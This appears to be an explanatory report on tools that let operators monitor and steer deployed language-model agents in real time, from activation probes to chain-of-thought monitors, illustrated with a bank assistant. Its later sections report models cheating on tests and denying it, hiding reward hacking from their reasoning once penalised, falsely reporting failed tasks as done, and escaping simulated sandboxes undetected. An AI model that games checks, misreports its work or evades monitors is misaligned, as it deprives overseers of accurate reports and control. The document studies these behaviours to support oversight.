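# Interpretability tools for real-time operator oversight of deployed language models

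## What it means to oversee a language model while it runs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it. Companies first used these models to answer questions, and now also run them as agents that write software, search files, send messages and, at some banks, move money. Human oversight of these systems means monitoring what they do and intervening when something goes wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define oversight as a deliberate activity that technology may support, and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe.

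Interpretability research tries to explain how a model arrives at its output. In principle, an operator could use interpretability tools to oversee a model directly, following its reasoning while it runs and changing that reasoning before it leads to harm. How far this is possible depends first on how the model works, which determines what the operator can observe and where they can intervene.

### From tokens to actions

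A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software converts the prompt (the text that the model is to continue) into a sequence of integers, each of which stands for one entry in the model's vocabulary. The model turns every integer into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list for each token, drawing on the tokens that came before. The intermediate lists are the activations. What a layer does to them depends on the weights, the billions of numbers that training has set and that stay fixed while the model runs. After the last layer the model assigns a score z to every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

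P(next token = i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. An answer of 300 words takes roughly 400 rounds. Because the text appears one token at a time, a person or a program can read it and stop it before it is complete. Each round also produces many activations. A model with 60 layers and a list of 8,000 numbers per layer would compute 480,000 of them for each token.

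Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or between their answers. It is worth reading because it consists of ordinary tokens that the model takes as input for whatever it writes next. But it doesn't record all the activations that produce it, so a computation can shape the answer without appearing in the text.

An agent adds a second program, the harness, which connects the model to tools such as a command line or a payment system. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final message. A turn runs from the user's input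 to that message and can include hundreds of tool calls.

The model only writes text, and a separate program called a harness carries out its requests, such as sending a payment. The harness is therefore the obvious place for a checkpoint. At least in Codex, though, this checkpoint is incomplete because the sandbox that restricts what commands can do covers only Codex's own shell tool, and tools from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

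### Developer, host, operator and user

In March 2026 the British bank Starling launched an assistant that carries out tasks for its account holders (The Next Web, *Starling launches an AI banking assistant that actually does things*, 2026). If a customer says she needs £500 for a trip to Paris in July, the assistant works out a monthly amount and sets up automatic transfers into a separate pot. Google is the developer, the organisation that trained the model; in Starling Bank's announcement, a Google Cloud director credits Gemini. Google Cloud is the host, whose computers run the model. Starling is the operator, which deploys the model for a purpose and is responsible for its use. The customer is the user.

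The parties involved in running a model have access to different information. A request for a transfer has to reach the bank's own systems, where the bank can inspect or refuse it, but the model's activations arise on the host's machines. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need direct access to weights and activations. An operator that runs an open model on its own computers has that access because it is its own host, while one that rents a proprietary model depends on what the developer and host choose to share.

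European law uses the words differently. In *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, "operator" covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. One organisation can hold several of these roles at once (*Recital 83*), and a bank in the EU that offers an assistant under its own brand could well be both deployer and provider.

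### Three familiar powers and two newer ones

When an agent goes wrong, operators can already shut it down, limit what it may do, or have the model retrained. Interpretability research could also let them monitor the model's reasoning and change it partway through.

| Power | When it acts | How selective it is | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutting down | As soon as someone gives the order | Stops all work, good and bad | Lost service, half-finished tasks |
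| Setting boundaries | Before a run, and at each attempted action | By type of action, whatever the reason for it | Useful actions that fall under the ban |
| Retraining | In later runs, after a problem has come to light | Changes the model for every task | Money, delay, side effects |
| Monitoring reasoning | During a run | Case by case, if the monitor is accurate | Computing, some delay, false alarms |
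| Changing reasoning | During a run | One step of one run, in principle | Engineering, damage to work that was sound |

Boundaries are the most dependable of these, because they work without any knowledge of the model. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that in October 2026 several large US banks decided that outside AI agents may see customers' accounts but may not move money on their own. The banks do not run these agents and need no access to their reasoning to enforce the rule. However, the rule blocks legitimate transfers, such as rent payments, as well as fraudulent ones.

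Retraining changes a model more deeply, by altering its weights, and takes longer. Orgad and colleagues note that it is expensive and can unexpectedly change other behaviour. An operator that rents a model usually has to ask the developer to retrain it. Gaube and colleagues classify retraining as systemic oversight, which prevents future harm, rather than real-time oversight, which halts or overrides a single output before harm occurs.

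A monitor is any system that examines a model's text, actions or activations and scores them for a stated problem. Black-box monitors use only text and actions, while white-box monitors use activations, often through a probe, which is a small classifier that detects one property. Monitors are appealing because a model can make two identical transfers for different reasons, and a monitor that detects those reasons could distinguish the transfers when a boundary on the model's actions could not. A monitor has no effect unless a person or program acts on its score.

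One way to change the model's reasoning is through text, for instance by pausing the agent and adding an instruction. The other is through the activations, which the host alters during the run so that the model continues differently. Researchers usually mean this second method when they speak of steering. Orgad and colleagues consider such targeted interventions efficient and affordable compared with retraining, but not yet fully practical.

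*Behavior Cue Reasoning* (May 2026) combines monitoring with intervention. It trained models to produce special token sequences that signal particular behaviours as they reason, including some that would otherwise stay internal. An external monitor watches for these signals. In an efficiency task, it tries to stop the model once the correct answer has appeared, and in a safety task, it makes the model keep reasoning when it would otherwise commit to an unsafe action. The model must be trained to produce the signals, so an operator could not simply add the method to a rented model.

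### How fast "real time" has to be

Oversight happens in real time if there is enough time to detect a problem, decide what to do and make the intervention take effect before the harm occurs. Whether a tool meets that condition depends on which step of the process it attaches to.

At 50 tokens a second, a moderate speed, a model writes about 37 words a second. An adult reads about four words a second, so the model writes about nine times faster than an operator can read, and only another program can act between one token and the next.

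A tool call can take a fraction of a second, such as reading a file, or many minutes, such as running a long computation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Nobody reads along with a turn that long. A model writing without a break for 45 minutes at the speed assumed above would produce about 100,000 words, or seven hours of reading, though real totals are lower because tools take up part of the time.

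A human review takes seconds for a simple approval and can take hours for a complicated case, so it can come in time only if the agent waits. Claude Code waits for approval before every action by default, but many users switch this off. Anthropic found full automatic approval in roughly 20 per cent of new users' sessions and in more than 40 per cent of sessions among users who had completed 750. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening. That may be right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. The figures do not measure how many harmful steps users missed.

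Retraining takes days at the least and often months. It cannot rescue the run that revealed the problem.

The deadline varies just as much. A draft payment does no harm until the bank executes it, but a dangerous instruction streamed to a user's screen has reached the user as soon as it is legible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions taken through its public interface are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If so, an operator could hold those few for a person to review and let the rest pass. The estimate is limited because Claude itself classified the actions, one tool call at a time, and Anthropic cannot reliably link separate requests into a session or see what its customers' systems do afterwards. A series of individually reversible steps can still cause irreversible damage.

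### Misuse, mistakes and unwanted conduct

A monitor also needs a target. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper from Google DeepMind, sort risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that it will. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The word "knowingly" covers a lot here, including a bias picked up in training and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide, so unwanted conduct by a model is a broader matter than deception. (They name a fourth area, structural risks, in which no single person or system is at fault.)

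At a bank, for example, a customer might try to talk the assistant into revealing someone else's balance, the assistant might misread £50 as £500, or it might fail to set up a transfer but report success even though its own records of the task show the failure. The evidence is in a different place in each case. Misuse tends to show in what the user asks, perhaps across several conversations. The misread sum may come with sincere reasoning, so it can only be caught by comparing it with the customer's request. In the case of the false report, an operator can't rely on the model's account of its own work, because that account is what's in doubt.

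This is why a good result on one target is poor evidence about another. A probe that distinguishes honest from deceptive answers in a test may have detected deceptive intent, or only features of false sentences. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes stress tests that distinguish the two. The model has to be sarcastic, play a role or act confused, so that it says false things while clearly not trying to deceive anyone. If the probe flags sarcasm, it is responding to something other than an intention to deceive.

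Honest mistakes are a separate difficulty because there may be no sign of trouble to find. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) tests whether four open models notice an error separately from whether they change course after one, using up to 550 mathematics problems. The models responded to expressions of uncertainty that the researchers inserted, but failed to monitor themselves as they worked. These models are small, with 7 to 15 billion weights, and larger ones may do better. Still, an operator who relies on the model to express doubt could miss its errors.

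Remedies for one kind of risk do not reliably work for another either. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current techniques for aligning models plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, but a simpler assistant that follows instructions more faithfully will also follow a thief's instructions more faithfully. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their scope because they expect ordinary safety engineering to prevent most severe harm from them. However, they define severe harm as harm to humanity at large. A bank has to worry about much smaller harms, and it will probably spend more time on models misreading amounts than on models scheming.

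Real cases also mix the categories. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy its own weights, and recommend using the safeguards for both categories.

### What a claim of real-time oversight has to answer

If a supplier tells a bank that its product allows real-time oversight of the assistant, the bank should first ask who can see which information. In Codex, according to Bolin, the customer's software receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block that only the server can decrypt, so the summary is the only part of the reasoning that an operator using that software can read.

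The next question is how reliably the monitor works, and on which of the three targets. Reliability should be reported as both the detection rate, the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags, because either is easy to improve at the expense of the other. Both rates can change when the cases no longer resemble those in the test. Gaube and colleagues add that when a person has to read the alarm, that person must notice the relevant sign and interpret it correctly, which a figure for the software alone does not cover.

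Whether a warning arrives in time depends on when the action it concerns takes effect. A score that arrives two seconds after a token is early enough to stop a payment the harness is still holding, but useless if the payment has already been sent.

Finally, oversight depends on what the person who receives the warning can do about it. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the authority and skill to intervene, and whether a workable intervention exists in the situation. They write that oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A bank employee who can see an alarm but has to ask the host to stop the agent is close to that position.

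## Getting access to the model's reasoning and internal states

Developers of closed models, such as the Gemini model behind Starling's assistant, keep the weights private and sell access through an interface that takes prompts and returns output. By default, the bank sees only that output. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it.

### What closed models return

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all withhold the raw chain of thought of their current models and offer a summary instead. OpenAI returns the summary only when an operator requests it, and may first require the operator to verify their organisation. Google also makes summaries optional, and some reasoning steps come back without one, according to its *Gemini thinking*, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, and newer models such as Claude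 Fable 5.2 return an empty field unless the operator requests a summary. Some Claude models may also refuse a prompt that asks for their internal reasoning in the answer. Operators pay for all reasoning tokens, including those they can't read.

Anthropic says it summarises its models' reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI removes earlier reasoning from a conversation when, for example, the operator switches to another model family. It calls this a safeguard against distillation, or training one model on another's output.

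A summary of a model's reasoning is a poorer basis for monitoring than the original text. At Anthropic, a second model writes the summary, so a monitor would be reading one model's account of another's reasoning. In OpenAI's own products, the summariser also filters out harmful content, according to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025). This protects users but removes what a monitor needs to find, so a summary with no harmful content is weak evidence that the reasoning had none.

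The interfaces also prevent operators from editing the reasoning, because the companies either store it on their own servers or, as in Codex, send an encrypted copy for the operator to pass back unchanged. With the newest models, editing other parts of the conversation can also cause problems. Suppose a bank's agent has read an email containing a fraudster's instructions, and the bank deletes those instructions from the conversation before the agent continues. GPT-6.2 would lose the reasoning it had done since reading the email, though that may be desirable here, and the newest Claude models could reject the request with an error. Adding a warning at the end of the conversation avoids both problems.

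None of the three companies' guides to reasoning offers a way to read or change activations. Despite its name, OpenAI's *Mid-turn steering* sends new text to a model while it is working and does not edit its activations directly.

### Third-party hosts and self-hosting

Operators who use a closed model through another company's cloud get much the same access to its reasoning. AWS's *Extended thinking*, a guide to using Claude on Amazon's cloud, says that Claude 4 models also return summaries there and that customers who want the full text should contact their account team. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, an older guide, referred such requests to the sales team and limited them to rare cases.

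Open-weight models give operators more access. OpenRouter, which gives operators one interface to many hosts, can return the reasoning text of models that support it, according to OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens*. Anyone who runs OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models can read their raw chain of thought, and OpenAI asks hosts to pass it on by default. OpenAI also warns operators not to show this text to end users, because it may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions to the model. Activations are harder to get from a host, because the host would have to install extra software to capture them.

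| Arrangement | Written reasoning | Activations | Changing the reasoning during a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model, developer's interface | Summary, on request | Not offered | By adding text |
| Closed model, third-party host | Summary; full text by special arrangement for some older models | Not part of the standard service | By adding text |
| Open-weight model, third-party host | Raw text, if the host returns it | Only if the host captures them | Through text; through activations with the host's help |
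| Open-weight model, operator's own machines | Raw text | All of them, with added software | Through text and activations |

### Reading activations without stopping the model

An operator that hosts its own model will normally use a serving engine, a program that runs the model for many users at once. The standard version of vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not give access to important internal states, so operators who use it have to do some engineering to get that access. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) presents a plug-in that can save or alter selected activations.

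The main difficulty is that, at each step, a serving engine combines tokens from many requests into one table, with a row for each token, and passes it through the model's layers. One step might hold three tokens of customer A's prompt in rows 1 to 3 and a newly written token for customer B in row 4. In the next step, row 1 could belong to another customer. Monitoring software that lost track of whose token was in each row would raise an alarm about the wrong customer.

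*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) solves this by reading the engine's schedule at every step. The schedule lists the requests in row order, with the number of tokens already processed for each and the number in the current step. The software uses this to work out which request each row belongs to and where the row's token is in the conversation.

Undercurrent is an open-source library that attaches hooks to the model, small functions that run whenever a chosen layer finishes its work. A hook copies the rows it needs from the graphics processor (GPU) into ordinary memory and passes them to a probe. If the probe runs inline, the model waits for its verdict, so the probe can stop the request. The delay per token is roughly

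delay ≈ m × (t_copy + t_probe)

where m is the number of activation lists that the probe reads for each token, and the two times are those for copying and scoring one list. If the probe runs asynchronously, it takes copies from a queue while the model carries on. This adds no waiting, but a warning may arrive some tokens late.

A slow asynchronous probe can also fall behind until its queue is full. Khatri tested this with a probe that took 100 milliseconds per activation list, about twice as long as the model needed to write a token. When the software discarded lists that did not fit in the queue, the model kept its pace but the probe missed about half of the 1,008 lists. When the software made the model wait, the probe received every list but the model's speed fell by 53 per cent. An operator has to choose in advance between missing lists and slowing the model, and also decide what happens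 when an inline probe returns no result in time. For an agent that makes payments, stopping is the safer default.

Khatri measured how much inline probes slowed GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on a laptop CPU. Eight probes added 1.28 milliseconds per token, or about 2.7 per cent. The same probes would take up a larger share of the time on a GPU, where the model generates each token much faster, but Khatri does not say how large. On vLLM, where support is still experimental, a stopped request generates at least one more token. An inline probe with a time limit also delays every other request in the same batch while the engine waits for it.

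Mistakes in the software that reads a model's internal states can go unnoticed. In Llama models running on vLLM, a hook in the obvious place captures only part of a layer's output, not the running total that researchers usually train probes on. A probe would still produce scores from this incomplete output.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes capturing activations from a far larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion weights and runs on eight GPUs. The software quickly copies the activations to a reserved area of GPU memory. Separate processes then move them to ordinary memory, sort them by conversation and write them to disk, so writing to disk doesn't slow the model down. Goodfire measured a speed of 14,000 tokens a second, but on texts that already existed. A model reads existing text much faster than it writes new text, so the figure is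 a poor guide to the speed of live monitoring.

Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, captured activations while models were generating text. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen3 with 4, 14 and 32 billion, on four GPUs. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer's activations to show which token ranked highest at that point. Their method saves the activations during a single run and converts them into tokens afterwards, while the method they compared it with runs the model again for each layer. On the smaller Llama model, this raised the speed from 0.6 to about 25 tokens a second, a gain of up to 41 times, and they report that activations took up to seven times less memory.

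There is reason for caution about these figures. The abstract gives a speed of 20 to 100 tokens a second, but the averages in the tables run from 17 to 28.5. The tables do not support the claimed memory saving, and the caption of one speed table still contains a note to replace dummy values with measured results. Another table lists results for layers 35 and 62 of the smaller Llama model, which has only 32 layers. The gain of 41 times is relative to a very slow method. An operator would want to know how much monitoring slows the model, and the tables do not show this. The conversion into tokens happens after the model has finished, so the system as tested gives an operator a record of the run but no warning during it.

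### How much to store

Take a model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per layer, each stored in 2 bytes. One token then produces

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB

A session of 10,000 tokens produces about 13 GB of internal states, so a bank with a thousand such sessions a day would have to store 13 TB daily. Desai and colleagues calculate the same rate, 1.97 GB for 1,500 tokens. Their figure triples if the operator also keeps the intermediate results within each layer. A probe that reduces each token to one 4-byte score needs 40 KB for the whole 10,000-token session, about 330,000 times less.

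An operator that stores only the scores can't run a new probe on past sessions. If the bank learns of a new kind of fraud in June, the scores from May won't help it look for earlier cases. A good alternative for an operator that hosts its own model is to keep the text of each session and the exact version of the model. The text and the weights together determine the activations, apart from small rounding differences, so the operator can recompute them when it needs them. The text of a 10,000-token session takes up only about 40 KB. At Goodfire's reported speed, recomputing one layer's activations for the session would take an eight-GPU machine less than a second. An operator that rents a closed model can't do this because it has neither the weights nor the full reasoning text.

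Activations also raise privacy concerns, since the model computes them from what users type. Khatri recommends that operators disclose what they monitor and keep the data only as long as they need it. Any legal duty to keep records would limit how soon they may delete it.

### Who can act on which output

Most people involved in oversight could not use 13 GB of activations. Orgad and colleagues list five audiences for interpretability, along with an action each might take and the output that action would need. The last column of the table below applies their list to a bank's assistant.

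| Audience | Possible action | Output needed | Example at a bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers and researchers | Select training data; remove or strengthen a behaviour | Analysis of individual data points; methods for changing behaviour | The developer traces misread amounts to faulty training examples |
| Deployment engineers | Debug failures in one application | Explanations of the model's errors | The bank's engineers learn that the model confuses two date formats |
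| Domain experts | Check the reasoning; improve procedures | Explanations in terms of their own field | A fraud specialist learns that the payee's details came from an unverified email |
| End users | Trust or override an output | A plain-language reason; simple controls | A customer sees why the assistant proposed a transfer and cancels it |
| Policymakers and auditors | Enforce compliance or transparency | Summaries of the whole system | A supervisor compares the rates of missed fraud and false alarms |

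An operator's engineers and domain experts have different needs. A fraud specialist who receives a probe score of 0.93 still has to find out what is wrong with the payment. The same score may be enough for an engineer who is checking whether the probe works. Before paying for access to internal states, an operator should decide who will use the output and what they will do with it.

### Self-hosting, developer monitoring or a contract

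Self-hosting gives an operator the most access. The operator keeps customers' data on its own machines and decides when the model changes. But it has to buy or rent the hardware, and the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB at 2 bytes each, more than most single GPUs hold. It also needs specialist staff, because interpretability methods are technically complex, which Orgad and colleagues count among the main barriers to using them. They also point out that concern about powerful frontier models motivates much of this research, although those models are often proprietary. A bank that switched to a weaker open-weight model to monitor it might see the model's mistakes more clearly but also have more of them to deal with.

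The operator can instead rely on monitors that the developer runs. The developer already has the raw reasoning and activations, and can use them without revealing trade secrets. But the developer decides what to look for, and it may care a great deal about users who want help with a cyberattack and very little about a misread rent payment. The operator may also learn little about what the monitor found. For example, when a Claude model refuses a request for its internal reasoning, Anthropic can return the category of the refusal without the evidence behind it.

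Under a contract for alerts and records, the host could run a probe for a problem that the bank has chosen and return a score with each response, while keeping the weights and raw reasoning secret. A rough version of the software exists, as Khatri's library includes a sample server that returns probe verdicts with the model's text. The offers of full reasoning text for Claude 4 suggest that developers will negotiate over access to some extent. The bank could not inspect the probe, so the contract would need to let it measure the detection and false positive rates on its own test cases. This looks like the most promising route to white-box monitoring for an operator that needs a frontier model, but it depends on the developer's consent, and a small operator has little bargaining power.

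### Checking the tools again after a change

Whoever runs a probe has to test it again whenever the model changes. A simple probe computes

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations at one layer, and w and b are numbers learned from examples. The probe raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After retraining, the same conversation produces slightly different activations, h + δ, and the score moves by w · δ. Suppose a fraudulent request used to score 2.1 against a threshold of 2.0. If the update moves the score by −0.3, the probe misses the request, even if the model's answer is word for word the same. A larger update could change how the model represents fraud altogether, and w would then no longer point in a useful direction.

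Compression has a similar effect. Operators often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run but introduces rounding errors into its activations. Even small errors can push borderline cases across a threshold. Similarly, a steering direction that reduced an unwanted behaviour in one version of a model may reduce it less in the next, or change something else.

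Khatri warns that new model versions, new prompt templates and new subject areas can all make a probe less accurate, but does not measure by how much. An operator therefore needs its own set of labelled cases, and should run them through the changed model before it goes live. If the detection rate has dropped or false alarms have risen, the operator can adjust the threshold or retrain the probe. The operator should also check any update to the serving engine. Before releasing a version of Undercurrent, Khatri compares the activations from two engines and requires them to match to within one part in a thousand.

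Monitors that read text can also fail after a model upgrade. Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries of its reasoning by default, but Claude Opus 5.5 returns an empty field unless the operator changes a setting. If the operator's monitor treated empty text as harmless, it would stop raising alarms while still running.

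## Monitoring the reasoning the model writes down

Another program, usually a second language model, can read a model's chain of thought without access to its activations. Companies, outside testers and governments already run such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI systems can do and how they behave. The method works only as far as a model writes down the reasoning that matters, and the evidence on whether models do this is mixed and getting less favourable.

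### How one model checks another

A bank assistant might report a failed transfer as complete. To check for such false reports, software gives a second model a prompt containing the customer's request, the assistant's chain of thought, and its tool calls and their results, along with a description of the problem to look for and a scoring scale. The second model finds an error message followed by a claim of success and returns a score, say 92 out of 100, with a one-sentence explanation. If the score exceeds a threshold, an ordinary program blocks the next action, stops the run or alerts a person.

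Some monitors run before an action takes effect. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 describes one in Codex, called auto-review. When the agent requests a tool call that needs elevated permissions, another model reviews the request and either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

Other monitors run alongside the agent. The same report describes how OpenAI now monitors its own research, checking reasoning, tool use and sequences of activity for signs of deception, data theft or sabotage. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. That is fast enough for harm that builds up over hours, but would be too slow to stop a payment that clears in seconds.

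How well a monitor works depends heavily on what it is instructed to look for. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, caught frontier models cheating on cybersecurity tests and then asked them about it. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the models did not reliably admit it and described their behaviour as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. They often said it was permitted, and they rarely flagged the cheating in their reasoning. A monitor that searches for a confession will miss such cases, so it does better to compare what the agent did with what the operator allowed.

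### Actions, reasoning or both

The monitor in the bank example reads everything, but many monitors see less. The table shows how this weakens monitoring. Its last column reflects the access that developers of closed models allow.

| What the monitor reads | What it can catch | What it is likely to miss | Who can run it on a closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | A transfer to a payee the customer never named | A harmful action that looks routine; a plan not yet carried out | Operator or developer |
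| Reasoning only | A stated plan to hide a failed transfer | Anything the model does without writing about it | Developer |
| Both | A claim of success that the reasoning contradicts | Conduct that looks normal in both | Developer |

The best-known measurement comes from Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They studied a coding agent that had learned to cheat, for instance by making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. GPT-4o, a weaker model than the agent, monitored it. GPT-4o detected about 60 per cent of the cheating when it saw only the agent's actions, and about 95 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought.

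OpenAI's later study, *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), covers many more situations. It combines a monitor's two error rates into one score:

score = detection rate × (1 − false positive rate)

A monitor's score is its detection rate multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. A monitor that flags everything detects every harmful case but scores 0, because its false positive rate is 1, while one with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent scores 0.81. In practical settings, monitors that read the chain of thought did better than monitors that read only actions. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes frontier models of the time as generally but not perfectly monitorable.

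Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Whoever deploys a model can therefore choose a small model that reasons at length over a larger one that reasons briefly. The small model can match the larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing overall. Asking the agent follow-up questions and passing the answers to the monitor also helped. Giving a weak monitor more time to reason helped too, especially when it could read the agent's chain of thought.

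These rates are less exact than they look. In one common design, researchers give the model a harmless task and a secret harmful one, and the monitor has to detect whether the harmful one succeeded. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* points out that the researchers often cannot tell whether it did, so they rely on rules of thumb that mislabel some cases. A monitor's correct judgment can therefore be scored as an error.

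Operators have good reason to read both a model's reasoning and its outputs where possible. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to produce outputs that were misleading when compared with its own reasoning. Someone who read only the outputs would have missed the discrepancy. Research reported in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) suggests that monitoring can also fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

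### Whether the text reflects the computation

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If the model switched to A, the hint had very probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

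In a second experiment, researchers trained models in environments where a flaw in the scoring let them earn rewards for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99 per cent of cases. In five of the six environments, their written reasoning mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

METR replied in August 2025 with *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. It argued that a model can use a clue such as a professor's opinion without writing anything down, because the clue takes no working out. METR therefore gave models clues that were useful only after more calculation than they could do without writing. The chain of thought nearly always showed the model working with these clues. A chain of thought can leave out small influences on an answer and still reveal a long calculation on which the answer depends.

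The two findings are compatible, but METR's is more relevant to an overseer worried about elaborate plans. A model planning a theft over many steps must keep track of the plan somewhere, and the chain of thought is the obvious place. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations, adds that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to, which is a weaker reason for optimism. The paper calls chain-of-thought monitoring promising but fragile, and recommends using it alongside other safety methods.

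METR's argument doesn't cover much of what worries an ordinary operator. A model can misread £50 as £500, or report a failed transfer as complete, without any planning. To catch these problems, the bank depends on the model's habit of writing down its reasoning, and training can change that habit.

### What happens when training rewards clean reasoning

A developer that finds talk of cheating in a model's reasoning may be tempted to train it away. Baker and colleagues tried this by adding a penalty to the reward that the agent received during training:

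reward = task score − λ × monitor's suspicion of the reasoning

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose that passing a test earns a reward of 1, that the monitor's suspicion is 1 when the agent writes about cheating and 0 when it does not, and that λ is 0.5. On a test that the agent can't pass honestly, an honest attempt earns 0, cheating openly earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training makes the highest-reward behaviour more common, so it favours cheating without mentioning it. In the experiments, the penalty reduced cheating at first. With enough training, the agent cheated again, but its chain of thought no longer showed it, so the monitor did not detect it.

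The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats monitorability as one consideration among several. Some safety methods train on the reasoning text by rewarding a model for sound individual steps. According to the brief, such methods may turn out to be the right choice even if they make the text less useful for monitoring.

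Operators can make the same mistake. A bank that fine-tunes an open-weight model on conversations its monitor has passed is also rewarding reasoning that looks clean. It is safer to base the reward on the outcome of the task and leave out the reasoning text. Summaries may withhold information from operators, but if a separate model makes the text presentable for readers, the developer doesn't need to train the reasoning to look presentable.

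### Newer models are harder to monitor

Many of the properties that make models monitorable are now weakening, some of them faster than AISI expected. AISI published three documents on monitorability on 2 December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) is the technical report, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general reader. The technical report follows up *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast from May for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how oversight might erode.

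METR's reply to Anthropic depends on one of these properties, the model's need to write its reasoning down at all. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, with difficulty given as the time a strong competition student would need. Earlier models could solve problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes at most. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

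A separate group reached a similar result with a broader set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that are probably 15 to 40 minutes long. The range is wide because Astra solves nearly everything in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes only at the end of the decade. Anthropic has likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more without writing its reasoning. Time horizons measured on mathematics don't translate directly to tasks like planning a fraud, but models clearly need their chain of thought for a shrinking range of tasks.

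AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do anything similar in ordinary use without being told to.

A third test matters most to operators of closed models because its monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the code name DERWENT, scored 32 per cent. The figure for Mythos 5.2 excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused the task, so about 16 per cent of all its runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45).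 AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions.

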